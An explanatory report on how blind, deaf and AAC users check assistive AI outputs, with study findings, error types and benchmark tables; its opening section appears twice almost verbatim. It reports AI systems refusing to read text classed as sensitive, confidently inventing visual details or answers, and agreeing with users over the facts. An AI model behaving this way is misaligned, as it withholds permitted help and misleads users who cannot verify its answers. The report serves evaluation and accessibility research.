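# Aligning assistive AI for users who cannot independently check its outputs

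## What blind, deaf and nonspeaking users can and cannot check

Assistive AI is software that stands in for a sense or for speech. Blind and low-vision (BLV) people, who cannot see well enough to inspect an image reliably, photograph things and have an AI model describe them. Deaf and hard-of-hearing (DHH) people, who cannot hear well enough to follow speech reliably, read captions from automatic speech recognition (ASR). People who cannot rely on speech use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), tools and methods such as phone apps that show a typed message or play it aloud. Newer AAC apps also suggest words or whole sentences.

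Assistive AI is meant to convey a source, such as a printed label, a doctor's speech or the message a person has in mind. Most people who use AI can check an odd-looking answer against its source, but many assistive users can do so only in part or not at all. This makes alignment both more important and harder to confirm, where alignment means that the system tells its user the truth and acts for that user.

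### Three everyday cases

A blind person can photograph a medicine bottle and ask an app for the dose. The app runs on a multimodal model, an AI model that takes images or audio as well as text and answers in words. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) followed 20 blind and low-vision people who used such an app for two weeks in late 2024. The researchers had built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o to resemble commercial apps. Participants asked about medicines and dosages, and some answers confused 100 mg with 200 mg. Such an error is a hallucination, an output that states something the source does not contain. Users cannot detect it from the wording, because the sentence reads equally well with either number.

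In the second case, a deaf patient sits across from a masked doctor and reads captions on a tablet. Hughes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Role of Medical Caption Technology to Support Physician-Patient Communication*, staged such visits for ten deaf and hard-of-hearing adults, with medical students playing the doctor. Participants trusted the captions in 26 of the 29 visits they rated. The word error rate (wrong, missing and added words, divided by the number of words spoken) ranged from about 12 to 23 percent per visit. The researchers calculated this rate by comparing the captions with professional transcripts, which the patients did not have during the conversation.

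The third case comes from *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025), a first-person account by Tobias Weinberg, who has used AAC full-time for over a decade. He types on his phone and usually shows people the screen. He trained a language model on seven months of his own messages, then used its suggestions in daily conversation for three months. When a labmate did not know what a knish was, Weinberg typed the first two words of an answer and the model supplied the rest: "a Jewish food that's basically a pastry filled with stuff like potatoes". He judged the completion both accurate and in his own tone. Another time, while describing a piece of research, he accepted a suggested ending that was true and useful, although he had not set out to say it.

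### The verification loop

To check an output, the user has to reach the source, compare the output with it, notice any error, and get the error corrected. These four steps make up the verification loop, and the step that fails differs from user to user.

| Who is checking | Reach the source | Compare | Notice an error | Correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLV user with an image description | No, or only in part | Only what touch, sound, memory or remaining sight can reach | Mostly errors that sound wrong | New photo, another app, or a sighted person |
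| DHH user with captions | No, or only in part | Only what lip reading or remaining hearing can reach | Mostly errors that break the sense | Ask the speaker, often through the same captions |
| AAC user with a suggested sentence | Yes | Yes, if the user can read the draft | Usually | Possible, but slow and tiring |
| Communication partner (the person an AAC user is talking with) | No | No | Only if the message seems out of character | Ask, and wait for another message |

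Several works point out that blind and low-vision people cannot visually check a description against its image. One of them, *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025), notes that they rely on workarounds instead, such as looking for details that clash with the context. Kim, Oskiper and colleagues (2026) call this situation a verification asymmetry in *Beyond Being Accurate*.

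Deaf users are in a similar position with speech. As Arroyo Chavez, Feanny and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television*, a caption reader does not know what the speaker intended to say, and even hearing transcribers cannot be entirely certain of it. Two transcribers may write down the same audio differently. So the reader has to spot and correct errors from context, at the speed of the conversation, without knowing whether the speaker misspoke, the captions were wrong or the reader misunderstood.

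Context helps users catch errors that produce nonsense, but it helps less when the error is plausible. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 blind people about how they handle mistakes. One was so used to hearing a web address end in "dot corn" that they automatically corrected it to "dot com". Another used an app that turned "10/01" on a work document into a deadline of October 1, when the date was January 10. Context gave little reason to doubt this, because October 1 is a reasonable deadline. I expect a wrong dose to be hard to catch for the same reason.

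## What blind, deaf and nonspeaking users can and cannot check

Assistive AI is software that stands in for a sense or for speech. Blind and low-vision (BLV) people, who cannot see well enough to inspect an image reliably, photograph things and have an AI model describe them. Deaf and hard-of-hearing (DHH) people, who cannot hear well enough to follow speech reliably, read captions from automatic speech recognition (ASR) software. People who cannot rely on speech use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), which covers tools and methods such as phone apps that display a typed message or read it aloud. Newer AAC apps also suggest words or whole sentences.

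Each output of assistive AI should convey a source, such as a printed label, a doctor's speech or the message a person has in mind. Most people who use AI can go back to the source when an answer looks odd, but many assistive users can do so only in part or not at all. This makes it both more important and harder to confirm that the system is aligned, in the practical sense that it tells its user the truth and acts for that user.

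### Three everyday cases

A blind person can photograph a medicine bottle and ask an app for the dose. The app runs on a multimodal model, an AI model that takes images or audio as well as text and answers in words. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) followed 20 blind and low-vision (BLV) people for two weeks in late 2024 as they used an app the team had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to resemble commercial ones. Participants asked it about medicines and dosages, and some answers confused 100 mg with 200 mg. Such an answer is a hallucination, an output that states something the source does not contain. A user can't detect the error from the wording, because the sentence reads equally well with either number.

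In the second case, a deaf patient sits across from a masked doctor and reads captions on a tablet. Hughes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Role of Medical Caption Technology to Support Physician-Patient Communication*, staged such visits for ten deaf or hard-of-hearing adults, with medical students playing the doctor. Participants trusted the captions in 26 of the 29 visits they rated. The word error rate (wrong, missing and added words, divided by the number of words spoken) ranged from about 12 to 23 percent per visit. The researchers calculated this rate by comparing the captions with professional transcripts, which the patients did not have during the visits.

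The third case is a first-person account from Tobias Weinberg, who has used AAC full-time for over a decade. He types on his phone and usually shows people the screen. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) describes how he trained a language model on seven months of his own messages, then used its suggestions in daily conversation for three months. When a labmate did not know what a knish was, he typed the first two words of an answer and the model supplied the rest, "a Jewish food that's basically a pastry filled with stuff like potatoes". He judged this accurate and in his own tone. Another time, while describing a piece of research, he accepted a suggested ending that was true and useful, although he had not set out to say it.

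### The verification loop

To check an output, the user has to reach the source, compare the output with it, notice any error, and get the error corrected. These four steps make up the verification loop, which fails at different steps for different users.

| Who is checking | Reach the source | Compare | Notice an error | Correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLV user with an image description | No, or only in part | Only what touch, sound, memory or remaining sight can reach | Mostly errors that sound wrong | New photo, another app, or a sighted person |
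| DHH user with captions | No, or only in part | Only what lip reading or remaining hearing can reach | Mostly errors that break the sense | Ask the speaker, often through the same captions |
| AAC user with a suggested sentence | Yes | Yes, if the user can read the draft | Usually | Possible, but slow and tiring |
| Communication partner (the person an AAC user is talking with) | No | No | Only if the message seems out of character | Ask, and wait for another message |

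Blind and low-vision people cannot visually check a description against its image, as *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) notes. They rely instead on workarounds, such as watching for details that clash with the context.

Deaf users are in a similar position with speech. *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television* (Arroyo Chavez, Feanny and colleagues, 2024) points out that a caption reader does not know what the speaker intended to say. Even hearing transcribers cannot be entirely certain of it, and two of them may write down the same audio differently. So the reader has to spot and correct errors from context, at the speed of the conversation, without knowing whether the speaker misspoke, the captions were wrong or the reader misunderstood.

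Context helps blind users catch some AI errors much better than others. For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people about how they handle mistakes. One had heard web addresses end in "dot corn" so often that correcting it to "dot com" had become automatic. For another, an app turned "10/01" on a work document into a deadline of October 1, when the date was January 10. Nonsense like "dot corn" prompts a second look, but October 1 is a plausible deadline, and a wrong dose is likely to seem plausible too.

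An error can also be an omission. In *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026), researchers played the part of an AI and read out descriptions of 3D models, which ten blind and low-vision participants rebuilt in clay. The descriptions gave participants a fair general impression of a model but did not let them specify changes to it, because that required knowing about features they had not known to ask about. Similarly, a description of a medicine label could skip a warning even if everything it included was true, and the user would have no cue to ask for the rest.

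A user who suspects an error may still be unable to find the right answer. One of Alharbi's interviewees photographed a room with two apps, and one described an object as a clock while the other described it as a hat. This was a useful warning, but it did not settle what the object was. A deaf patient who asks the doctor to repeat a drug name will read the repetition in the same captions, which may get the word wrong again. The system that Hughes and colleagues tested had trouble with medical terms.

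AAC users can do the first step without help, since they know what they mean to say. Many can also read the draft before anyone else does, though people who compose with symbols because they do not read may find it harder to check text that a model writes for them. The problems are mostly in the fourth step. Text-based AAC can be as slow as two words a minute, and some users select letters with a single switch that they may have to press several times per letter. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reports that correcting errors can be frustrating and can dominate a user's time. The studies it cites for this concern autocorrect and dictation, not AAC, but slower input should make the problem worse. It can therefore be sensible to accept a sentence that is nearly right, even for a user who sees exactly what is wrong with it. Weinberg types on a full keyboard, so his account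 probably understates the pressure to do this.

His communication partners could see the words on a screen but had to guess whether he or the AI had written them. Some attributed suggestions to him before he had accepted them, and one friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." Frisch and colleagues also worry that a partner will think the AI controls the message when the user does. Researchers have similar trouble checking whether the output matches what the user meant. They often ask participants to copy fixed phrases, which makes errors easy to count, but in ordinary use only the user knows the intended message.

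Checking an output against its source requires access to both. AAC users have both when a system suggests a sentence for them to say. In the mock medical visits, the doctor had both, because a second tablet showed the doctor the captions the patient was reading. A doctor who glanced down could have caught a garbled drug name. When a blind user at home has an assistant read a medicine bottle, there may be nobody present who can compare the label with the output.

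### What users can still check

Most of these users still have some way to check an assistive system's outputs. Of the 20 people in the diary study, 13 identified as blind and seven as having low vision, and they described their sight as anything from no light perception to partial sight. The ten patients in the captioning study reported mild to profound hearing loss. All of them wore hearing aids or cochlear implants, and eight read lips at least sometimes, although the doctors' masks prevented this. One said that captions would not replace lip reading because visual cues still mattered.

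Users can also check some outputs by touch or sound. An app told one participant in a study by Alharbi and colleagues that a package was possibly ice pops or an ice cream bar, but the participant felt the cellophane and knew it was corn on the cob. Other participants shook cans to tell beans from corn.

How much a user can check depends on what the output describes. *The Perceptual Gap* (Choudhury, 2026) observes that a single description can mix parts that a user can verify by touch, hearing or smell with parts that are hard or impossible to verify, such as colour or background details. For example, an assistant might describe "a small plastic bottle of ibuprofen, 200 mg, on a wooden kitchen counter". A blind user can feel the plastic and the bottle's size, hear the tablets rattle, and recognise the counter. They can check the drug name only if they remember buying the bottle or keep it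 in a particular place. They cannot check the dose, which is the part that matters, and the accuracy of the other details may make it sound more reliable than it is.

Whether users can check a description also depends on where they are. In Choudhury's example, a user can verify the background of a picture taken in their own house but not of one taken outdoors. The same app's descriptions are therefore easier to check in a familiar kitchen than at an unfamiliar bus stop, where the user may need them more. This is an argument from a position paper rather than a measured result, and Choudhury says that researchers still need to learn what people with sensory disabilities themselves consider verifiable.

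Choudhury also considers the gap in explanations less severe for audio than for vision. Developers often explain an image model's answer with a heat map laid over the picture, which is useless to someone who cannot see the picture. The usual displays for audio are already visual, so a deaf user can at least look at them, although the speech itself remains inaccessible.

Users can also check an answer by asking other people. One participant in the diary study asked the app whether a piece of cheese had blue mould on it. The app's answer was no, but a friend standing nearby said yes. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that low trust ratings typically came after the user had acted on a wrong answer or asked a sighted person straight away. Overall trust averaged 3.76 out of 5, while 22.2 percent of the answers to users' follow-up questions contained something false. If users lower their ratings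 mainly when they catch an error, a good rating partly reflects errors that nobody caught. The trust ratings in the captioning study need similar caution, because the researchers did not ask which errors people had noticed. Many of the wrong words may have been harmless, and the patients may have followed the conversation well.

### Why "check the answer" fails

People who use AI are usually told to check its answers, which is good advice where checking is easier than doing the task. Glazko, Yamagami and colleagues (2023), in *An Autoethnographic Case Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence's Utility for Accessibility*, tried AI tools on their own access needs for three months, as a team of seven researchers with and without disabilities. A researcher with brain fog was happy to let a model format references, despite its errors, because checking a reference took less effort than building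 one. Summaries of papers were harder to check because that meant reading the paper, which brain fog had made difficult. The researcher did catch one bad distortion, in a summary of a paper they already knew very well.

A blind programmer on the team had the same problem. He could read the code a model wrote for an app and thought it looked right, but he could not tell whether the screen layout was right. When he showed a colleague a chart he had made with AI help, the colleague said it made no sense. The team concluded that AI was least useful to them when checking its output required an accommodation that was the same as, or similar to, the one the AI was meant to provide.

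Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues gave their participants a version of the usual advice, which was to use the app freely but not to base critical decisions solely on its output. That was surely right for a study, but for a blind person alone with a bottle of tablets, it amounts to "find someone who can see". The app's main attraction is that it works when no such person is around, or when the matter is private. Some people narrow what they ask, which is prudent but gives up much of what the tool is for. Alharbi and colleagues' participants avoided tasks that were hard to verify and likely to go wrong, such as looking for stains on clothes, and one mostly used AI in low-risk situations, often where he or she already had the information.

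### What the user needs from the system

If users cannot check an output themselves, more depends on how the system behaves. An honest assistive system presents as fact only what its evidence supports and marks guesses as guesses, though it can still be wrong. Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If an app reports 90 percent confidence on each of a hundred labels, about ninety of those readings should be correct. A blind user with a well-calibrated app would at least know which medicine labels it was unsure about, and could ask a pharmacist to check those bottles.

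Abstention means declining to answer because the evidence is too weak. It differs from refusing because a topic is sensitive, though Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues call both abstention. When asked to read text, their app mostly declined in the wrong cases. It refused to read material it classed as sensitive, but gave confident-sounding answers when the text was unreadable.

A principal is a party whose instructions or interests an AI system is meant to serve. The user is one, and the developer or a clinic that supplies the device may be another. Principal fidelity means serving the user's instructions and interests without quietly substituting someone else's. For example, Weinberg kept profanity and dark humour out of his model's training data because he did not trust it to swear at the right moments and wanted to do that himself. If a manufacturer applied the same filter to every customer's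 model without telling them, the suggestions might look identical, but the manufacturer would have made the choice instead of the user.

For AAC, fidelity to the user is close to what researchers call conversational agency. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) describes this as a person's capacity to express and achieve their goals in conversation, including saying what they want, when and how they want. These aims can conflict in fast conversation, where some AAC users accept less control over the wording to get a joke in on time. Fidelity therefore can't just mean suggesting as little as possible.

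## How AI describes images for blind users, and the errors it makes

An image description app turns a photo into numbers, the numbers into text, and the text into speech. Errors can start with the photo, because the user may not know whether the object is in the frame, in focus or the right way up.

### From photo to spoken answer

Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who use AI to identify products such as food, toiletries and medicines. About two-thirds of those who answered the question said that taking a good photo was the hardest part. Most needed two or three photos to get the information they wanted.

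Some apps try to help users take better photos. Microsoft's Seeing AI beeps as a barcode comes into view, and Be My AI, the AI feature of the Be My Eyes app, may suggest taking another picture. But only six of the 86 respondents felt very or extremely confident that they knew why a photo was not good enough. One complained, "It's not enough to just say the photo's not of good quality", and wanted to hear how to fix it. This respondent added that many people who have been blind since birth have no idea how to deal with photos.

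The app sends the photo to a multimodal model, usually with the user's question and some instructions from the developer. An image encoder, a neural network trained on pictures, typically divides the photo into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The model processes these lists and the words of the question as one sequence. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same process for video, with each frame adding to the sequence.

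The model uses this sequence to calculate a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Suppose a medicine label is blurred and the answer so far is "Each tablet contains". The model might give "200 mg" a probability of 55 percent and "100 mg" 40 percent. It will probably continue with "200 mg", and the rest of the answer will read as if the label had been clear. Many apps let the model pick a less likely word some of the time, so a second request about the same photo can produce a different dose.

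Finally, the answer goes to a screen reader, software that reads on-screen text aloud or sends it to a braille display. It receives the words but not their probabilities, so the user hears "200 mg" in the same voice whether its probability was 55 percent or 99 percent.

### How a model fills gaps

When a photo is unclear, the model relies more on what it learned in training, such as which words and objects usually appear together. Hildebrandt (2026) explains in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* that developers train these models to give the most likely response, not to judge whether they have enough information.

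Inferring a product's name from part of its label often helps. Garg and colleagues tested a photo of Tide Pods, a laundry detergent, framed so that only "Tid" and "DS" were visible. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both supplied the full name. But such inferences can also be wrong. Molmo 72B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, identified a carton of O Organics almond milk as Horizon Organic, a different brand. It seems to have relied on the word "organics", although the two cartons look nothing alike.

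*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) measured a similar effect with blurred scientific figures. Descriptions by GPT-5.2 scored 88.9 out of 100 when the context could supply the blurred information and 81.7 when it could not.

A model can even describe an image it has not received. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 522 visual tasks, then repeated them with the images and videos removed. The score fell from 53.6 percent to 6.6 percent, but some answers still cited detailed visual evidence. One task was to identify what had probably created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and what in the scene supported that conclusion. Given only the text of the question, the model answered that it was a flash flood or mudflow, and cited "torn-away banks with exposed roots, uprooted trees, broken logs".

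A missing image is a more extreme case than a bad photo, and the tasks were not designed around blind people's needs. But this was a leading model in late 2026, so the problem persists in newer models.

### Types of error

For *Beyond Visual Perception*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 people who used Be My AI, ten of them blind and four with low vision, and collected 50 of the app's descriptions from participants and social media. Participants found the app useful for understanding their surroundings and for social situations, but it sometimes described things that were not there. It also got people's age or gender wrong and gave subjective opinions about fashion choices and about how people and animals were interacting.

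In a misreading, the photo contains the right information but the AI misreports it, for example by reading "8mg" on a label as "6mg". Garg and colleagues' respondents reported some absurd mistakes, such as green beans identified as spark plugs. Others were more dangerous because they were nearly right, as when an app told one respondent that a can of pears was peaches, to which her husband is very allergic. Another respondent said that AI had given medicine names completely different from those on the packet.

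On a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently), respondents rated accurate captions that lacked critical information as the most frequent error, at 3.82, and completely made-up captions as the least frequent, at 2.66. One person who wanted to know the colour of a lipstick said the app might read out everything except the colour.

These ratings cover only errors that people noticed, and a missing colour is easier to notice than a missing warning or a plausible but invented detail. The survey shows which errors frustrate users most, but the true order could be different.

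Omissions are hard for AI to spot too. In *VIABLE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures of visual assistants into 12 types and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 insert them into good answers about short videos. One altered answer left out a seating area and wrongly said the path was safe. Seven models then tried to name the type of failure. The best, GPT-5.4, was right 52.6 percent of the time when an answer contained one failure, even with two guesses. Omission was among the hardest types for it to identify.

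Describing everything would avoid some omissions, but listening takes time and attention. Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 108 studies of navigation technology in *From White Canes to Edge AI* and warned that constant audio can make navigation worse. Blind travellers need their hearing for other things, such as following the flow of traffic.

The last kind of error is a firm answer to an ambiguous question. Hildebrandt describes a visually impaired person who holds two almost identical medicine boxes, picks the one the AI points to, and later finds it was the wrong one. If someone in this position asks "Is this my blood pressure medicine?", a good assistant would ask which box they mean. Zhao and colleagues count failing to ask for clarification as a separate type of error, and GPT-5.4 had trouble recognising it too.

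Xie and colleagues found a milder version of the problem, in which Be My AI sometimes described a scene in general terms when the user wanted one specific thing, and the user had to ask follow-up questions to get it. The social media descriptions date from September 2023 to March 2024, when the app ran on GPT-4. The interviews are good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often it happens, especially with current models.

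### How photo quality affects product captions

Garg and colleagues used VizWiz, a large public collection of photos taken by blind people, to measure how often bad photos lead to bad captions. They selected 729 clear photos of products and 1,130 with flaws such as blur, bad framing or rotation. Each photo had to be clear enough for at least three of five crowdworkers to describe it. The researchers recorded the product, brand and variety in each photo, then checked all 7,436 captions from four models by hand, without knowing which model had produced each one.

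A caption had to get the product, brand and variety right, with no major false details. The table gives the percentage of correct captions.

| Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws (729) | 98.5 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| Any flaws (1,130) | 74.9 | 71.7 | 44.1 | 36.1 |
| Blur only (143) | 78.3 | 79.0 | 49.7 | 51.7 |
| Bad framing only (250) | 83.6 | 76.4 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
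| Rotation only (55) | 89.1 | 87.3 | 70.9 | 34.5 |
| More than one flaw (670) | 69.4 | 66.9 | 36.1 | 27.8 |

Blur reduced accuracy the most overall. In the researchers' statistical model, it cut the odds of a correct caption by 88.3 percent. That corresponds to a smaller drop in probability, from about 97 percent to about 82 percent for GPT-4.1 and a package with no rounded label or large block of text.

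Blur tended to affect small print more than large print. Given a blurred box of Chewy Lemonhead & Friends sweets, Llama recognised "Lemon Head" but missed "chewy" and "& Friends". This mistake is trivial for sweets, but allergens and doses are usually in small print too.

The study had too few overly dark or bright photos to analyze the effect of poor lighting separately. Survey respondents thought lighting affected captions, but less than blur or framing did.

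The pass mark was strict, so a caption could fail without being false, for example by naming the right soup but leaving out the flavour. The researchers also told the models to avoid vague language, which may have encouraged guessing. On the other hand, they left out photos that most crowdworkers could not recognise, which would presumably have been harder for the models too. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and its successors probably do better on the same photos.

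Better models can only help when the photo contains the information the user needs, and often it doesn't. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 265 VizWiz photos of medicine packages, which found that only 46 percent were legible. Yet more than 45 percent of their respondents said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to read a medication label. When the label is illegible, the app has to tell the user that a new photo is needed.

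### Tests built around what users need

Blind people ask about more than product labels. Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025), from the University of Copenhagen and Heriot-Watt University, began *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* by asking users what they wanted. They recruited 106 respondents through an online research platform. Hildebrandt reports that this was the total before the team removed people without a visual impairment, while the paper's appendix gives it as the number left afterwards.

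Eighty-seven percent of respondents used AI as a visual assistant or would consider doing so. Inaccuracy was a major complaint, and respondents often said they struggled to verify the answers. They also reported trouble with handwriting, Braille, currency, signs, and cultural or social cues.

The researchers used these answers to choose five tasks: describing photos, answering questions about photos, reading Braille, recognising objects in video, and answering questions about video. They tested 13 open models small enough to respond fairly quickly, though not every model did every task. The table shows the best and worst scores out of 100.

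| Task | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Describe blind people's photos | PaliGemma, 81.0 | Molmo, 70.9 |
| Describe photos with cultural content | Qwen2-VL, 76.9 | Molmo, 47.4 |
| Answer questions in English | PaliGemma, 75.6 | Molmo, 40.2 |
| Answer questions in 34 other languages | Qwen2-VL, 44.9 | PaliGemma, 16.9 |
| Transcribe Braille | Qwen2-VL, 73.8 | Idefics3, 2.0 |
| Recognise everyday objects in video | Qwen2-VL, 69.8 | Phi-3.5-Vision, 52.2 |
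| Recognise assistive devices in video | MiniCPM-V 2.6, 44.2 | VideoChat-Flash, 20.8 |
| Describe an object's colour, shape or number in video | LLaVA-Video, 78.2 | LLaVA-NeXT-Video, 56.0 |
| Say where an object is in video | VideoChat-Flash, 64.1 | Phi-3.5-Vision, 46.3 |
| Recognise that a video cannot answer the question | MiniCPM-V 2.6, 17.7 | LLaVA-Video, 7.7 |

The tasks use different scoring methods, so a 75 in one row may not be as good as a 75 in another. The models are much smaller than those in leading commercial apps and several generations old. The study is more useful for showing where a model that seems good at describing photos can fail a blind user.

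Researchers read 100 captions each from Qwen2-VL and Idefics3, the two best models on culturally specific photos, and found that about a third were accurate but generic. For example, a caption might describe a South Korean 500 won coin as an elegant coin with a bird on it, which is true but does not tell the user what the coin is worth.

PaliGemma had the best score for questions in English and the worst in other languages. Its training data included VizWiz questions, which gave it an advantage in English, and it often replied in English whatever the language of the question. Translation errors in the test may explain some of the drop, since the researchers used machine translation and found errors in about a sixth of the items they checked. But even Qwen2-VL, the most consistent model, scored no higher than 49 in any language other than English.

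Seven of the eight models tested could barely read Braille. Qwen2-VL scored 73.8, and the next best scored 9.9. Training Llama 3.2 Vision on Braille sentences raised its score from 8.5 to as high as 86.4, with most of the gain coming within the first 30,000 examples. So the models' main problem was probably a lack of Braille in their training data, which developers can fix if they think to add it. The test used computer-generated images of Braille with added blur and distortion, and photos of real embossed dots may be harder to read.

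Assistive devices seem to have been similarly neglected. Every model tested on video was worse at recognising objects such as Braille displays than everyday household objects. Phi-3.5-Vision often mistook Braille readers and audiobook players for generic electronics such as remote controls. A blind person may need to find these assistive devices several times a day.

In the video tests, the lowest scores came from questions that could not be answered from the video. One question asked what was written on a parcel, which the video did not show clearly enough to tell. The model answered "Amazon", a sensible guess for parcels in general that gave the user no information about this one.

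### Live video

Live video could solve some of the problems with photos, because the user can move the camera until the object comes into view. But the system may also need to do new things, such as warn a walking user of a step before they reach it, without being asked.

VIABench tests models on 761 videos totaling about 47 hours. Visually impaired people recorded or shared 530 of them, and trained annotators staged the rest. In the first task, the model has to warn of hazards unprompted and stay quiet when there is nothing useful to report. In the second, it answers questions using only what the camera has shown so far. In the third, it guides a user step by step, for example while they adjust the camera or reach for something. Many of the recordings have blocked views, bad exposure or an upside-down camera, and the model should tell the user when the camera no longer gives a usable view.

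Liu and colleagues found that current models still struggled to give comprehensive support, and especially to warn users without being asked. Even a correct description of a step helps little if it comes after the user has tripped. The researchers chose online videos that met their quality standards, so everyday footage may be of lower quality.

### Why ordinary benchmarks overstate usefulness

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *@BENCH* (2025) points out that general benchmarks tend to prioritize broad applicability over the specific needs of people with visual impairments. Anders Søgaard, one of the Copenhagen researchers, told Hildebrandt that the images in the usual tests mostly came from sighted people. The subject was clear, the question was short and often in English, and the answer was obvious. A model can do well on such a test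 without being tested on blurred labels or questions that have no answer.

Garg and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 had an error rate of 1.5 percent on clear photos and 25.1 percent on flawed ones, so testing it only on clear photos would understate how often it makes mistakes. Blind people took the photos in both groups, so the difference comes from the quality of the photos, not from who took them. But sighted people can see that a photo is bad and retake it before they ask anything, which blind people can't easily do.

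Many researchers score captions automatically by how closely they match a reference text. Even on blind people's photos, this method can give a near-perfect score to a caption that gets the one important word wrong. Garg and colleagues checked captions by hand partly for this reason. They also worried that an AI judge would be too lenient about errors such as confusing Coke Zero with Diet Coke.

Popular test sets can also leak into training data. One VizWiz photo shows a blank CD, but one of the reference answers mistakenly says "blanket". Karamolegkou and colleagues found that Phi-3.5-Vision and MiniCPM-V answered "blanket" in several languages. The models had probably memorised the answer, which the benchmark would have scored as correct.

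## How blind users look for errors, and how many they miss

Blind people who use image description apps generally know that the apps make mistakes, and they check for them in several ways. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) asked 12 blind and low-vision people to judge an app's answers at home. On average, participants caught about half of the errors. They were holding the objects and knew to look for mistakes, so people may well catch fewer in daily life.

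### Ways of checking

Most of the methods below came up in the interviews by Alharbi and colleagues, whose participants were all totally blind except one.

| Method | What it can reveal | Time | Privacy | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch, sound or smell | The wrong kind of object | Seconds | Nothing shared | Kept |
| Background knowledge | Claims that conflict with what the user knows | Almost none | Nothing shared | Kept |
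| Implausible details | Garbled text and odd claims | Almost none, unless the user follows up | Nothing shared | Kept |
| Another photo | Errors due to one bad photo | Up to several minutes | The same company gets another photo | Kept |
| Another app or device | Errors that the two do not share | Up to several minutes | Another company may get the photo | Kept |
| A sighted person | Almost anything visible | Seconds to a long wait | The helper sees the material | Reduced |

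Touch is quick and private, but Hong and Kacorri point out that neither touch nor smell helps with a distant object or a scene. Even when an object is within reach, checking it by touch often depends on remembering how it feels. One of Alharbi's participants was looking for a lavender dress shirt and found one that Seeing AI described as light blue, but was fairly sure from the material that it was the lavender one. The material of an unfamiliar shirt in a shop would have given no clue to its colour.

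Background knowledge has the same limit. Another participant used Be My AI in a bar they knew well, and it named brands the bar did not sell. They suspected that the app had recognised one tequila, treated the next bottle as tequila too, and made up a brand. A first-time customer would have had no reason to doubt the brand names.

Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), in *More Than Just Access*, interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people and found that checking was easiest when participants already knew the subject. One used their own expertise to catch an error in a measurement task, without any warning from the system. Checking is therefore weakest when people need it most, because they often ask an app when they don't know the answer.

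Users also listen for details that sound wrong. Adnin and Das (2024), in *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, interviewed 19 blind people and had them try Be My AI on a photo of a man walking a dog. The app described a Rottweiler guide dog, and three participants doubted the breed because Rottweilers are rarely guide dogs. One of them told the app to prove that the dog was a guide dog. The app replied that it had assumed this because the man had a white cane. The dog wore no harness, and nothing else in the photo marked it as a guide dog.

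The same description put the cane in the man's left hand and the leash in his right, when it was the other way round. A user listening for odd details could not catch this error, because either arrangement is normal.

An odd detail can also be true. When Be My AI described a vending machine in a school staff room, one of Alharbi's participants was suspicious because they had worked in several schools and never come across one in a staff room. They waited for a colleague to finish a conversation, then asked, and learned that the machine was there.

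A second photo helps when glare, a bad angle or a hidden label caused the error. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report on their first six interviews. One participant takes three or four photos from different angles and believes the answer "bottle" after hearing it three times. This is a lot of work to identify one object, and it won't help if the model makes the same mistake from every angle.

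Asking the app again is a quicker but weaker check. When another of Sakib's participants asked whether a shirt was really red, the app apologised and called it maroon. This may have been a correction, but Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues note that these systems sometimes agree with users instead of giving accurate information. Be My AI described the white cane of one of Alharbi's participants as a hiking pole, and gave the same answer even after they asked whether it was a white cane. A changed answer is a reason for doubt, but users cannot work out which answer is right from whether the app changes or repeats its first one.

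A check works better when it uses different evidence. Two image apps may make the same mistake, but an app can look up a product by its barcode without interpreting the rest of the packaging. One of Sakib's participants scans the barcode on a can first, then checks whether the AI's description matches. Barcodes can be slow to find, though. One of Alharbi's participants said they spent about six minutes looking for one on a product from a Mexican shop, and Seeing AI then didn't recognise it.

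Some answers are easy to test by acting on them, though this would be unsafe for an answer such as a medicine dose. One participant used Be My AI to read the extension number on their work phone. Before giving the number to their family for emergencies, they called it to see if the phone would ring, and reached the school counsellor instead.

A sighted person, in the room or through a service such as Be My Eyes or Aira, can check the most, but the user has to find someone and let them see the material. One of Alharbi's participants needed less of this help after asking their father where on a utility bill to point the camera. Because the bill's layout never changed, the participant could then read the amount due without help and without photographing the account number.

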